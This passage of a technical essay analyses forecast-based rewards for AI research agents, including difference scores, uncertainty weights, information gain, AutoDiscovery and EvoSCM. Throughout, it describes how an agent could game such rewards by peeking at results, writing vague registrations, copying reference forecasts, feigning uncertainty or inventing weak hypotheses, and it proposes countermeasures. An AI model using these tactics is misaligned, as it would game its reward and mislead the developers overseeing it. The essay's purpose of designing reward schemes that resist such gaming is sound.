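| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.041 | −0.005 | −0.009 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +0.047 | +0.025 | −0.001 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.051 | +0.004 | +0.003 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.026 | +0.019 | −0.017 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.045 | −0.004 | −0.064 |

A different agent ranks first in each column. The order within a column could be due to chance, but the drop from the first column to the others is larger. Anyone who read the registrations could have achieved most of the skill that five of the agents showed against their own event rates.

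### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench, a public test of how well AI systems forecast world events, has a similar problem because its participants answer different questions. It began with plain Brier scores, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes as suitable only while everyone forecast the same questions. It now adjusts each score for difficulty. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives the formula:

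adjusted Brier score = (q − y)² − γ + γ̄

Here γ is the difficulty of the question and γ̄ is the average difficulty of the questions in the pool. For questions from prediction markets, γ is the squared error of the market price, so the first two terms are the difference score with its sign reversed. Questions generated from databases, such as whether a share price will rise, have no prediction-market price. For these, a statistical model splits the participants' scores into a forecaster part and a question part, and γ is the question part.

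Since March 2026, the leaderboard has reported an adjusted Brier Index,

100 × (1 − √(average adjusted Brier score))

where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The square root comes after the averaging, which keeps the distortion small.

A participant who submits the market price has a difference score of zero on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used this baseline to test 527 participants against the price on the day their forecasts were due. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 scored significantly worse than the price and none scored significantly better. Many of their raw Brier scores would look respectable without that comparison.

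The index also depends on the pool of questions. A group of expert human forecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on questions from July 2024. That margin stayed the same, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the average difficulty of the pool rose. The plain difference is the better choice for a training reward, because the pool changes as the agent proposes new experiments.

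### Experiments the reference forecaster misjudges

The difference score leads the agent to look for experiments that it can predict but the reference forecaster can't, instead of ones that everyone can predict. The experiments it finds aren't always informative. Suppose the agent notices that 95% of the examples in a test set have the same label. Without mentioning the imbalance, it registers the claim that a classifier that ignores its input will be at least 90% accurate. A reference forecaster that expects ordinary data might give this a 10% chance. If the agent reports 99%, its expected reward is 0.89² = 0.79, almost nine times the reward for C, for a fact that it could have stated in one sentence.

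The developer could give the reference forecaster the same data, code and papers as the agent. This would let it discover the uneven labels, but it could also remove the reward for C. If the reference forecaster studies where the existing model fails and also arrives at 80%, the agent gets no reward for its careful investigation. The developer has to decide which knowledge the agent should get credit for. A reasonable compromise is to let the reference forecaster inspect the files and run simple checks, but give it much less time than the agent.

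Small errors by the reference forecaster can also add up. If it gives coin tosses like B a 60% chance, an agent that reports 50% earns 0.01 on each, on average. Fifty of them fit into 100 hours and earn 0.5 in total, slightly more than five experiments like C. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each experiment would prevent this without changing the incentive to report honestly. If that amount were 0.02, each experiment like B would lose 0.01 and each one like C would still earn 0.07.

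An agent may not need to understand the experiments to find such errors. Foster and Hart describe a simple procedure for beating a badly calibrated reference forecaster. Each time the reference forecaster states a probability, the challenger reports how often events given that probability have occurred so far. If events that the reference forecaster puts at 70% happen half the time, the challenger will eventually report about 50% and gain 0.04 per event. An agent that can't see the reference forecasts could still learn the pattern from its rewards. The developer can remove most of this gain by making the same correction to the reference forecaster first.

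The model changes during training, which affects the use of a fresh copy as the reference. If the copy is frozen at the start, the agent will gradually earn rewards for general knowledge that any current model has. Updating the copy along with the agent means the same model makes both forecasts, and training could make it a worse forecaster when it acts as the reference, because those forecasts earn no reward. Rewarding the copy for its own accuracy would counter this, and the copy can't choose easy questions because the agent has already registered them.

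The choice of questions can affect a forecaster's score even after an adjustment for difficulty. Dominus found that the average ForecastBench participant did best relative to the market on questions where the price was closest to 50%. Performance relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain groups of questions, which is twice the expert forecasters' overall advantage. Among the 90 strongest participants, the difference was only 0.013. A research agent with the same pattern would have a reason to choose questions with uncertain outcomes, as the developer wants, but some of its apparent skill would come from that choice.

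### Misleading registrations

The reference forecaster reads the agent's description of the experiment, so the agent can gain by describing it vaguely. For example, a model's saved version with the highest validation accuracy will, almost by definition, do at least as well on the validation set as the last saved version. If the agent writes only "the selected version" in the registration, the reference forecaster might give this outcome a 70% chance. The agent can safely forecast 100% and earn 0.3² = 0.09, the same reward as for C.

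Sempere and Lawsen describe the same incentive among human forecasters. When a tournament rewards people for being more accurate than others, they gain by keeping information to themselves and even by spreading false information. Sempere and Lawsen think this may be why most forecasts on the platform Good Judgment Open came with blank comments. On the betting site PredictIt, people have published fake election polls that misled other bettors. Sempere and Lawsen also point out that a forecaster could open extra accounts and make bad forecasts with them, so that the real account looks better by comparison. For the same reason, a research agent shouldn't be able to choose, instruct or message its reference forecaster.

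A developer can make misleading registrations harder to write by requiring the agent to submit its evaluation code with the text and having a separate model restate the event from the code. The reference forecaster would then see how the agent selects the version. The developer can also collect two forecasts from the reference forecaster, one based on the agent's text and one based on the restatement. If they differ widely, the agent's wording has hidden something, and the developer can score the agent against the forecast based on the restatement.

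### Peeking

The difference score makes peeking more attractive relative to the other options. Under the accuracy reward, D only tied with A, so an agent could earn just as much without breaking any rules. Under the difference score, D earns 0.240, C earns 0.09, and A earns nothing.

Peeking increases the agent's reward per hour even if it doubles the time spent. If C takes 20 hours, a private run followed by the registered run takes 40. The agent earns 0.0045 per hour from the honest experiment and 0.0060 from the peeked one.

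No formula based only on q, r and y can distinguish peeking from careful study, because all three numbers can be the same in both cases. Answering this objection therefore requires evidence from outside the score, either from the agent's logs or from a separate system that runs the experiment on data the agent has never had access to. The difference score does help to decide where to look, since repeated forecasts of 99% against references near 50% are a good reason to inspect the logs. However, an agent might respond by reporting 90% instead, which would give it an expected score of 0.232 per experiment, only slightly less than it would expect from reporting 99%.

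### Skipping experiments and copying the crowd

Forecasters scored against a reference still have reasons to skip questions, though the reasons are different. By Sempere and Lawsen's Theorem 3, a forecaster who wants the best possible average difference score should answer only questions on which they expect to beat their current average. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and the forecaster is certain it won't happen. Reporting 0% gains 0.05² = 0.0025, but Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters average 0.05 or better, so this correct answer would lower their average. Similarly, an agent that has averaged 0.09 on experiments like C should refuse any experiment where its belief differs from the reference forecaster's by less than 0.3. It would turn down an experiment that it puts at 70% and the reference forecaster puts at 50%, even though that experiment might be well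 worth running.

Sempere and Lawsen note that skipping may be harmless if it directs forecasters' attention to where they can contribute most. The problem disappears if the developer adds up the scores instead of averaging them. An honest agent then never expects to lose by making another forecast, because its expected gain, (p − r)², can't be negative. If computing time is limited, the agent will still favor experiments with the highest expected gain per hour.

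However, adding scores up can give forecasters a reason to copy. By Theorem 4, if a forecaster's score is compared with the average of the others' Brier scores, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question can gain by repeating the crowd's average forecast. Suppose three outsiders forecast 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.633. If the event occurs, a forecast of 0.633 has a Brier score of 0.134, while the outsiders' scores average 0.150. If it doesn't occur, the figures are 0.401 and 0.417. The copier gains 0.016 either way, which is the variance of the three forecasts. An agent could therefore earn a reward without any knowledge by choosing experiments that outsiders disagree about and repeating their average forecast.

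The solution is to average the outsiders' forecasts first and score the agent against that average. An agent that copies the average then scores exactly zero. Metaculus, whose peer score lets copiers gain, hides the community's forecast at the start of many tournament questions. A research developer can hide the reference forecast until the agent has registered its own.

Hiding the reference forecast from the agent also matters when copying it would score zero, because an agent that forecasts worse than the reference could still improve its score by copying. Kanke's agents averaged −0.013 against the ensemble and could have reached zero by repeating its forecasts. On ForecastBench, the organizers' own models typically scored 51.5 on the index for market questions without seeing the market price and 68.1 with it. According to Dominus, submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9.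 A model that learns to do this gets a better score, but its forecasts give the developer no new information.

### How many experiments it takes to measure skill

The difference score depends on small gaps between forecasts, which chance can easily hide. For a given experiment, the score has two possible values that are 2|q − r| apart. An honest agent's score therefore has a standard deviation of

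2 |p − r| √(p(1 − p))

and the standard error of its average over n similar, independent experiments is this figure divided by √n. Setting the expected gain, (p − r)², equal to two standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 16 p(1 − p) / (p − r)²

For C, this is 16 × 0.16 / 0.09, or about 28 experiments. If the agent's probability is 0.6 and the reference forecaster's is 0.5, the number is 16 × 0.24 / 0.01 = 384. With that many experiments, the measured gain would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The agent would need roughly twice as many to pass that mark about 80% of the time.

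For D, the formula gives less than one experiment. Peeking therefore produces a much clearer training signal than honest research does.

In Kanke's comparison between the agents and their fresh copies, the agents' Brier score was lower by 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.021 to 0.009. The data are consistent with a useful advantage, no advantage, or a small disadvantage. If the true gain is 0.006 and p(1 − p) averages about 0.18, the formula gives a required sample of about 480 experiments, and Kanke had 412 with results. Those 412 came from only seven papers, so they were not fully independent.

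Comparisons between people and AI systems have the same difficulty. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports tournaments in which a team of the best bots competed against professional forecasters on the same Metaculus questions. In the last quarter of 2024, the bots' average peer score was −8.9, with an interval from −18.8 to 1. The bots also scored below zero in the other three quarters reported, and the four quarters together are stronger evidence than any one of them.

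Noise is less of a problem for training than for evaluation. An unbiased reward pushes the agent in the right direction on average, and training can use thousands of experiments without having to show a significant gain in any small group of them. At Kanke's cost of about $3 per experiment, 28 experiments would cost less than $90 and 384 about $1,200. Comparing the agent and the reference on the same events also removes the variation caused by differences in their difficulty. Murphy attributes 62% of the variance in forecasting performance to question difficulty and uses paired comparisons for this reason.

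A developer could also reduce the noise by favoring experiments on which the agent and the reference disagree strongly, since n falls with the square of the gap between their forecasts. But a large gap can come from the agent's insight, a badly informed reference forecaster or peeking, so these experiments need the closest checks.

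## Scaling the reward by how uncertain the outcome was

A developer can also multiply the agent's reward by a weight that is small when the outcome was easy to foresee. If r is the reference forecaster's probability, one such weight is

w = 4r(1 − r)

The factor of 4 sets the weight to 1 when r is 50%, and the weight falls to zero as r approaches 0 or 1. Another option is the entropy of r in bits,

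h = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

which has the same range but falls more slowly.

| Reference forecast r | Weight w | Entropy weight h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Experiment A would keep about 4% of its reward under the first weight and 8% under the second. B, C and D, which all have a reference forecast of 50%, would keep all of theirs.

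### Keeping the reward proper

A weight does not affect honesty if the developer fixes it before the agent forecasts and doesn't change it afterward. The expected reward for a report q is then

w · [p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)]

Since w is the same for every report, reporting q = p still earns the highest expected reward. With a weight of 0.36, for example, an agent that believes the probability is 0.7 expects an accuracy reward of 0.284 if it reports 0.7 and 0.270 if it reports 0.9. The only exception is a weight of zero, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one report over another.

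The weight must not depend on the outcome. Suppose a developer wants to pay more for results that surprised the reference forecaster, and so uses a weight of 1 − r if the event occurs and r if it doesn't. Call these two weights w₁ and w₀. Under a Brier-based reward, the agent's best report is

q = p w₁ / [p w₁ + (1 − p) w₀]

If the agent and the reference forecaster both believe 90%, this gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), so the agent should report 50%.

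In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain that multiplying any proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. In a simulation, they scored forecasters only on the highest 5% of observations. A forecaster who added 2.5 to every correct forecast had a mean squared error of 1.61 on those observations, compared with 2.12 for a forecaster who left the correct forecasts unchanged. Across all observations, the first forecaster's error was 6.96 and the second's was 0.67.

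The weight must not depend on the agent's own report either. If the developer set the weight to 4q(1 − q), an agent could make experiment A look uncertain by understating its confidence. An honest forecast of 99% would earn 0.039 on average, but a forecast of 61% would earn 0.80.

### Three ways to apply the weight

The accuracy reward, the negative Brier score and the difference score are all proper, and remain proper when multiplied by w. But they lead the agent to choose different experiments. The table gives an honest agent's expected weighted rewards.

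| Experiment | Weight w | w × accuracy reward | w × negative Brier score | w × difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, obvious | 0.04 | 0.039 | −0.0004 | 0 |
| B, noise | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| C, informative | 1 | 0.84 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| D, peeked | 1 | 0.990 | −0.010 | 0.240 |

Weighting the accuracy reward by uncertainty makes experiment A unattractive, but an experiment whose outcome is pure noise now earns almost as much reward as C. An agent that knows no more than the reference forecaster does best by registering coin tosses. If computing time is limited, coin tosses still earn far more reward per hour than experiments like C.

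Weighting the negative Brier score has the opposite effect. The rewards are now losses, and a small weight shrinks a loss, so A is again the best choice. The logarithmic score has the same problem because it is also never positive.

Without a weight, the accuracy reward and the negative Brier score rank experiments identically, because they differ only by a constant of 1. Multiplying by w turns that constant into w itself:

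w · [1 − (q − y)²] = w − w(q − y)²

The first term rewards the agent for choosing an uncertain event, regardless of its forecast. A developer who weights a reward by uncertainty therefore has to decide what level of performance should receive a reward of zero.

Setting the zero at the score for always answering 50% gives a reward of w · [0.25 − (q − y)²], which is 0 for B and 0.09 for C. This reward can still be gamed. An agent that only repeats the reference forecast can earn up to 0.0625 per experiment by choosing events with a probability of about 85%. If each experiment takes an hour, a hundred of them earn 6.25, compared with 0.45 for five experiments like C.

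The weighted difference score avoids this because it measures each forecast relative to the reference forecaster's score on the same event, so repeating the reference forecast earns zero at every level of uncertainty. Of the three forms, only this one rewards C more than both A and B without also rewarding noise or obviousness.

The unweighted difference score already gives the same results for these four experiments, so they don't justify adding the weight. The weight helps when the reference forecaster is slightly too cautious about obvious events. Suppose the agent finds a hundred one-hour experiments with certain outcomes, to which the reference forecaster assigns only 90% probability. The unweighted score gives 0.01 for each, or 1.0 in total, more than twice the 0.45 for five experiments like C. The weight reduces the total to 0.36, so experiments like C become the better use of 100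 hours.

The weight barely reduces the reward for coin tosses that the reference forecaster puts at 60%, because w is then 0.96. It also leaves the reward for peeking unchanged at 0.240.

### Uncertainty that an experiment can resolve

B and C have the same weight because r measures only how uncertain the outcome is, not whether the uncertainty comes from an unanswered question or from chance.

Research on curiosity in artificial agents met the same difficulty. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early systems rewarded an agent for observations it failed to predict. Random noise, like the random lights in Fickinger and colleagues' experiments, distracts such an agent. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Later systems rewarded expected information gain or learning progress, which is the rate at which prediction errors shrink.

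To calculate information gain, the developer needs a set of hypotheses, a probability for each, and the result that each one predicts. The expected gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) gives an equivalent definition:

expected information gain = H(result) − average of H(result | hypothesis)

where H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if somebody revealed which hypothesis was true, and so it measures the noise.

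Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and one gives the registered event a 90% chance while the other gives it 10%. The event's overall probability is 50%, so the total uncertainty about it is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis, 0.47 bits of that uncertainty remain, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because either result raises one hypothesis from 50% to 90%, which reduces the uncertainty about the hypotheses from 1 bit to 0.47.

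| Experiment | Event's probability under hypothesis 1 | Event's probability under hypothesis 2 | Weight w | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.53 bits |
| Weak test | 60% | 40% | 1 | 0.03 bits |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Obvious event | 99% | 99% | 0.04 | 0 |

Expected information gain is also low for experiments that are too small to detect an effect. In the earlier example with 100 test questions per model, the chance of a significant difference was 6.5% if the new training method worked and 5% if it didn't. If the method was equally likely to work or not, the expected gain is less than a thousandth of a bit.

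This measure is closely related to the difference score. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives expected information gain from the logarithmic score, as the expected improvement in a forecast about the hypotheses after the forecaster sees the result. The agent's difference score compares two forecasts of the event, both made before the experiment, while information gain compares forecasts of the hypotheses made before and after it.

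A developer could therefore replace w with the expected information gain, which also stays fixed while the agent forecasts. A coin toss would then earn nothing, even if the reference forecaster wrongly gave one side a 60% chance. Igoe and colleagues' system chose biology experiments by expected information gain, but it only had to judge whether a single hypothesis was true. In open-ended research, someone must first write down the competing hypotheses and what each predicts.

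Learning progress doesn't require such a list, but it can be hard to measure. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, a system that keeps written hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it acts. It did best when rewarded for plain prediction error, and worse when rewarded for learning progress, because learning progress was hard to estimate. To test whether an agent has learned, they suggest measuring its errors on predictions it hasn't practiced, before and after a set of observations. Its improvement is then compared with that of an agent that didn't see those observations. A developer could use the same test to check whether an agent had learned anything from an experiment, but it would take much more work than a single reference forecast.

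### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

A developer has to elicit a language model's prior probabilities. One method is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *AUTODISCOVERY*, a system that receives a dataset but no research question and looks for surprising findings.

Several copies of a language model propose an experiment, state a hypothesis about its result, write and run the code, and review the output. The system then measures how much the result changed the model's belief:

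1. It asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing the result. Suppose the model says yes 24 times.
2. It represents this belief as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats all probabilities as equally likely, the 24 yes and 6 no answers give Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 0.78.
3. It shows the model the result and asks another 30 times. Suppose the model now says yes 3 times.
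4. It adds the new answers to the old ones, which gives Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45.

*Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. In the original version, a hypothesis counts as a surprise only if the mean also crosses 50% or moves to or from exactly 50%, so the example counts.

A tree search uses the number of surprises as its reward. Each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones, and the search returns more often to branches that have produced surprises while still trying neglected ones. Agarwal and colleagues tested 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets from fields including biology and economics. Their tree search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods with the same budget, and did best on 17 of the datasets.

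The researchers also recruited people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject to judge hypotheses from four datasets. The Bayesian surprise reward, which measures a change in belief, was a much better guide to what surprised these people than the model's own judgments. They were surprised by 67% of the findings that the search produced with this reward. The figure was 11% when the search rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, 15% when it rewarded those the model judged interesting, and 21% when it rewarded those the model judged useful.

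But people didn't rate surprising findings as more valuable. They gave the findings from the Bayesian surprise search an average of 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for the other three rewards were almost the same, at 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness.

Bayesian surprise also doesn't screen out noise when the hypothesis is just a statement about the result. Suppose the hypothesis is that people with even-numbered IDs in a dataset have higher average incomes than people with odd-numbered IDs. The model might answer yes 15 times out of 30 before the experiment and all 30 times afterward. This counts as a surprise, although nobody has learned anything useful. To avoid this, the system would have to measure beliefs about a broader hypothesis that the result bears on.

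AutoDiscovery rewards the choice of hypothesis and doesn't score forecasts. Multiplying a forecast reward by the surprise AutoDiscovery measures would make the reward improper, because that surprise depends on the outcome. The answers collected before the result don't have this problem, so they can supply r.

But yes-or-no answers can exaggerate the model's confidence. If a model assigns a hypothesis a 75% probability and always picks the likelier answer, all 30 of its answers will be yes. The resulting Beta distribution has a mean of 0.97, and w is 0.12 when it should be 0.75. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the two answers with five, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They also let the model decline to comment, so that a lack of evidence produces a wide distribution, while evenly balanced evidence produces a narrow one. The revised search uses the change in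 the mean belief as its reward, which they found sufficient and easier to interpret than the divergence.

### Surprises that earlier results implied

AutoDiscovery compared every hypothesis with what the model believed before the search began, even after hundreds of experiments on the same dataset. If one experiment found that income falls with age in a certain group, a slight variation on that finding could count as a second surprise.

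In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened. Before asking for the model's prior belief, they showed it the 25 most similar hypotheses from earlier in the search and their results. They counted a surprise whenever the result then moved the average belief by at least 0.3. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3.

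The researchers describe 37.5% of the original surprises as spurious, but this is a net figure. The earlier evidence removed 53.5% of the original surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Some of the new surprises may be real, for example when earlier results point the wrong way, and others may come from the model misreading the evidence.

Human specialists in neuroscience and social science found a similar problem on a smaller scale when they looked at the five closest earlier results for each hypothesis. They judged these results informative about 13 of the 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of the 32 in social science, so those findings may not have been new.

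Correcting the reward did not improve the search. Runs with the old and new rewards found almost the same number of hypotheses that were still surprising given earlier evidence. The reward influenced which branch the search extended, but the system then picked at random from hypotheses it had already written for that branch.

The researchers therefore changed how the system picked hypotheses. They discarded a candidate if earlier results moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, removed duplicates, and favored the candidates least like those already tested. Together, these changes produced 30.6% more surprises by the new measure, or about 41 more in a run of 500 experiments. Removing duplicates accounted for about half of the gain.

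These experiments used fixed models to search, so a corrected reward might have more effect if it were used to train the agent. In either case, the reference forecaster needs access to the agent's earlier results. Otherwise the agent can repeatedly earn the full weight for variations on something it has already found. The researchers acknowledge that the system may then avoid some hypotheses even when weak or contradictory earlier evidence justifies another test.

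### Choosing experiments that separate rival explanations

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by keeping several explanations and looking for experiments for which they predict different outcomes. A language model writes each explanation as a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe which quantities affect which others and how.

In each round, the agent fits every model to the results so far and looks for the experiment where the models' predictions differ most. It records each model's prediction before running the experiment. Afterward, it works out what each model got wrong, revises the model, and rejects any revision that doesn't fit the earlier results.

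This procedure favors experiments like the strong test with predictions of 90% and 10%. It gives no reason to run an obvious experiment or a coin flip, because all the models make the same prediction in each case. But the disagreement between models has to be larger than the noise between runs. If two models predict improvements of 2 and 3 percentage points, and repeated runs vary by 5 points, a single run will barely distinguish them.

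One test used simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics. In one world, the remaining models' predictions of the force on a particle matched far from its source but differed at very short distances. At a distance of 0.01, the predicted accelerations differed by a factor of 2.39, so the agent ran its next experiment there. It chose a pair of runs over a four-run scan of several distances, which had a lower information score. The result was about 4 standard deviations from one model's prediction and 12 from the other's, and the agent kept the closer model.

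Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows how well the agent's final explanations matched the true laws when it used the language model GPT-5.5.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75.1% |
| No prediction recorded before the experiment | 63.5% |
| One causal model instead of six | 63.3% |
| Ordinary agent without EvoSCM | 51.6% |
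| Written hypotheses instead of causal models | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |

The system did worse with random experiments than the ordinary agent did with experiments it chose itself, so good explanations depended heavily on choosing good experiments. Recording predictions first also helped, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the agent no longer being able to explain away a wrong prediction after seeing the result.

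The agent received no reward for its forecasts, so it had nothing to gain by exaggerating the disagreement between its models. Zhao and colleagues also tested the system only in simulated environments and on computed estimates of material properties. Real experiments would be noisier and more expensive, and nobody would know the true law to check the agent's answer against.

### Who states the prior

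Both w and information gain depend on someone's beliefs before the experiment, so an agent that can influence those beliefs can raise its reward. In AutoDiscovery, the same language model proposed the hypotheses and supplied the prior beliefs. This was harmless because the model was no longer being trained. If training rewarded it for surprise, it could learn to appear uncertain by answering yes only half the time to claims it could otherwise identify as true.

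Scoring the prior for accuracy doesn't automatically prevent this. Suppose the developer asks the agent for a prior before it investigates, subtracts the prior's Brier score from its reward, and adds the weighted difference score. On experiment A, giving a prior of 50% instead of 99% raises the expected penalty by 0.24, but it also raises the expected difference score from 0 to 0.24, so the agent loses nothing by lying. To discourage lying, the penalty would have to count for more than the difference score. A simpler solution is to get the prior from a separate model whose reward doesn't depend on the agent's.

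A separate model still bases its forecast on the agent's description. If vague wording lowers that forecast for an obvious event from 99% to 70%, the weight w rises from 0.04 to 0.84. An agent that knows the event is certain would then earn 0.076, only slightly less than the 0.09 it would earn without the weight.

If the reward is based on information gain, the agent can also game it by inventing a weak rival hypothesis. For experiment A, it might propose that training silently failed and left the model no better than the untrained one. The registered event would have a 50% chance under this hypothesis and a 99% chance under the usual one. If the developer accepted that the two hypotheses were equally likely, the expected information gain would be 0.28 bits, more than half that of the strong test. Someone other than the agent therefore has to set the probabilities of the hypotheses as well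 as the forecast of the event.

### Valuable long shots

Some of the most important experiments will probably fail. Suppose outsiders give a new training method a 5% chance of halving training costs, and the agent has found evidence that the chance is 20%. The difference score is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the weight of 0.19 reduces it to 0.0043. Experiment C earns 0.09, about 21 times as much.

The agent's employer might value these experiments very differently. If success is worth 1 unit in C and 100 units in the long shot, their expected values by the agent's probabilities are 0.8 and 20, so the long shot is worth 25 times as much. Entropy gives a slightly higher weight, 0.29 instead of 0.19, but it also doesn't depend on what a success would be worth.

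One defense of the weight is that most events with a 5% chance are not valuable long shots. "The untrained model beats the trained one" could have the same r as a valuable long shot, and a formula based on r would give both the same weight. Long shots also usually fail, and an expected failure teaches little. Even an apparent success may be a false positive. If 5% of such methods work, and a test detects 80% of those that do but also gives a positive result for 5% of those that don't, more than half of the positive results will be wrong.

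A developer who wants long shots can use the difference score without the weight, which reduces C's advantage from 21 times to 4 times. The developer can also have someone other than the agent assign each experiment a value before the forecast, then multiply the reward by that value. The reward stays proper because the value is fixed in advance. However, estimating the value requires the slow expert judgment that forecast rewards were meant to avoid.

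Some long shots can also be split into stages. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on a small model, a 40% chance of then working on a medium one, and a 25% chance of then working on a large one. Its overall chance is 5%, but the weights for the three stages are 1, 0.96 and 0.75, so the agent can earn a reasonable reward at each stage for forecasting better than the reference forecaster. The agent should run each stage only if the previous one succeeded, which avoids the large-model run in four cases out of five.

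## Assigning the questions from outside and rewarding the choice of experiment separately

Reference forecasters and uncertainty weights adjust the agent's reward but still let it choose its experiments. A developer can instead give the agent an *assigned question set*, meaning experiments or questions chosen by someone other than the agent. The plain accuracy reward then works as intended, because the agent can't raise its score by choosing experiments with obvious outcomes.

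The expected accuracy reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². An agent that picks its own events can shrink p(1 − p) by choosing ones with obvious outcomes. When someone else picks the event, the agent can raise its expected reward only by forecasting better, either by finding information that makes the outcome more certain, which shrinks p(1 − p), or by reporting more accurately, which shrinks (q − p)².

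Suppose a developer assigns 100 experiments, of which 20 are like A, 30 like B and 50 like C. An agent that predicts 50% for every experiment like C has an expected average reward of 0.798. If it investigates them and becomes 80% sure of each outcome, that average rises to 0.843. The obvious experiments add 19.8 to the total in both cases, so they don't affect what the agent learns. Group-relative training would also cancel out their easiness.

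Assignment doesn't prevent peeking, so the developer still has to control the agent's access to the data and the results.

### Every question needs an answer

If an agent may skip questions, it can again choose which events it is scored on. In the set above, it could answer only the 20 obvious questions and average 0.99. The developer should divide the total score by the number of questions assigned and decide what score a skipped question gets.

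If a missing answer earns 0, the negative Brier score again makes skipping the best choice on every uncertain question. If the reward is 0.25 − (q − y)², an honest and well-calibrated agent has an expected reward of 0.25 − p(1 − p), which is never negative, so it has no reason to skip. An overconfident agent can still gain by skipping. If it reports 99% on events that happen 60% of the time, it loses 0.14 per question on average, and it can avoid this by skipping those questions instead of learning to report 60%.

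Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, gave AI agents this choice. They replayed the news from January to March 2026, one day at a time, to agents built on models whose knowledge ended earlier. Each agent had the same 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister, and could search the articles published up to the simulated date. It named up to five possible answers to a question and gave each a probability. The score was

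1 − Σ (p(o) − y(o))²

where p(o) is the probability given to answer o, and y(o) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the correct answer even if the agent didn't name it. A certain and correct forecast scores 1, a certain and wrong one scores −1, and abstaining scores 0.

Goel and colleagues proved that this score is proper. An honest, well-calibrated agent expects a score equal to the sum of its squared probabilities, so with 50%, 30% and 10% on three candidates it expects 0.35. This sum is never negative, so the agent never expects to lose by answering. The open-weight models nevertheless scored below zero in their standard setups, so they would have done better by not answering at all. One of them, Qwen3.6 Plus, answered only 36.7% of the questions, while every other model answered all of them. If its missing forecasts had been as poor as the ones it made,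 answering every question would have lowered its score further.

During training, a missing answer should earn the lowest possible reward, as an invalid probability does in *FutureWorld*. The agent then can't gain by skipping a question, however poor its forecasts are.

### Where the questions can come from

The simplest source of questions is a fixed set of experiments that someone has already run. The developer pays for them once and can reuse them for every model, and scores are comparable because all the models answer the same questions. But a model that trains on the set repeatedly may memorize the results, and other researchers may later publish the answers, so the developer also needs a separate test set and a supply of new experiments.

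Agents can also forecast each other's experiments, as the judges in Kanke's study did. This produces new questions whose answers nobody has published. But the proposing agent must not share in the reward for the forecasts. If copies of one model both propose and forecast, and training credits each proposal with the forecast score that follows, proposing experiment A earns 0.99 again. If the agents are ranked against each other, an agent that doesn't have to forecast its own proposals can also lower its rivals' scores by proposing coin tosses.

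The agents should also not see each other's forecasts before committing to their own. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of one model that could see the average of their current forecasts. Each copy was told it would be scored on how much it outperformed the others, which rewards having different information. Their forecasts still moved toward the average, while those of copies working alone moved apart.

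To remove the choice of threshold, a developer can ask for the whole distribution of a numerical result. A standard score for such forecasts is the *continuous ranked probability score*,

∫ (F(x) − 1[result ≤ x])² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is at most x, and the bracket equals 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. This is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, so lower is better. In experiment C, the agent expected the regularizer to cut the error by 1.84 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If that is correct, its expected score is 0.56. A reader who expected a cut of 1 point with the same spread would have an expected score of 0.76. The agent gets credit for knowing more, and there is no threshold to set at 4.2 points.

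An agent that chooses its own measurements could still game this score. A correct normal forecast has an expected score of the standard deviation divided by √π, so the expected score is ten times better when the standard deviation is 0.1 points than when it is 1 point. The agent could also improve its score a hundredfold by stating error rates as fractions instead of percentages, without changing the experiment. Someone other than the agent therefore still has to choose the quantity to forecast and its unit.

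### Scoring a sample of the agent's own proposals

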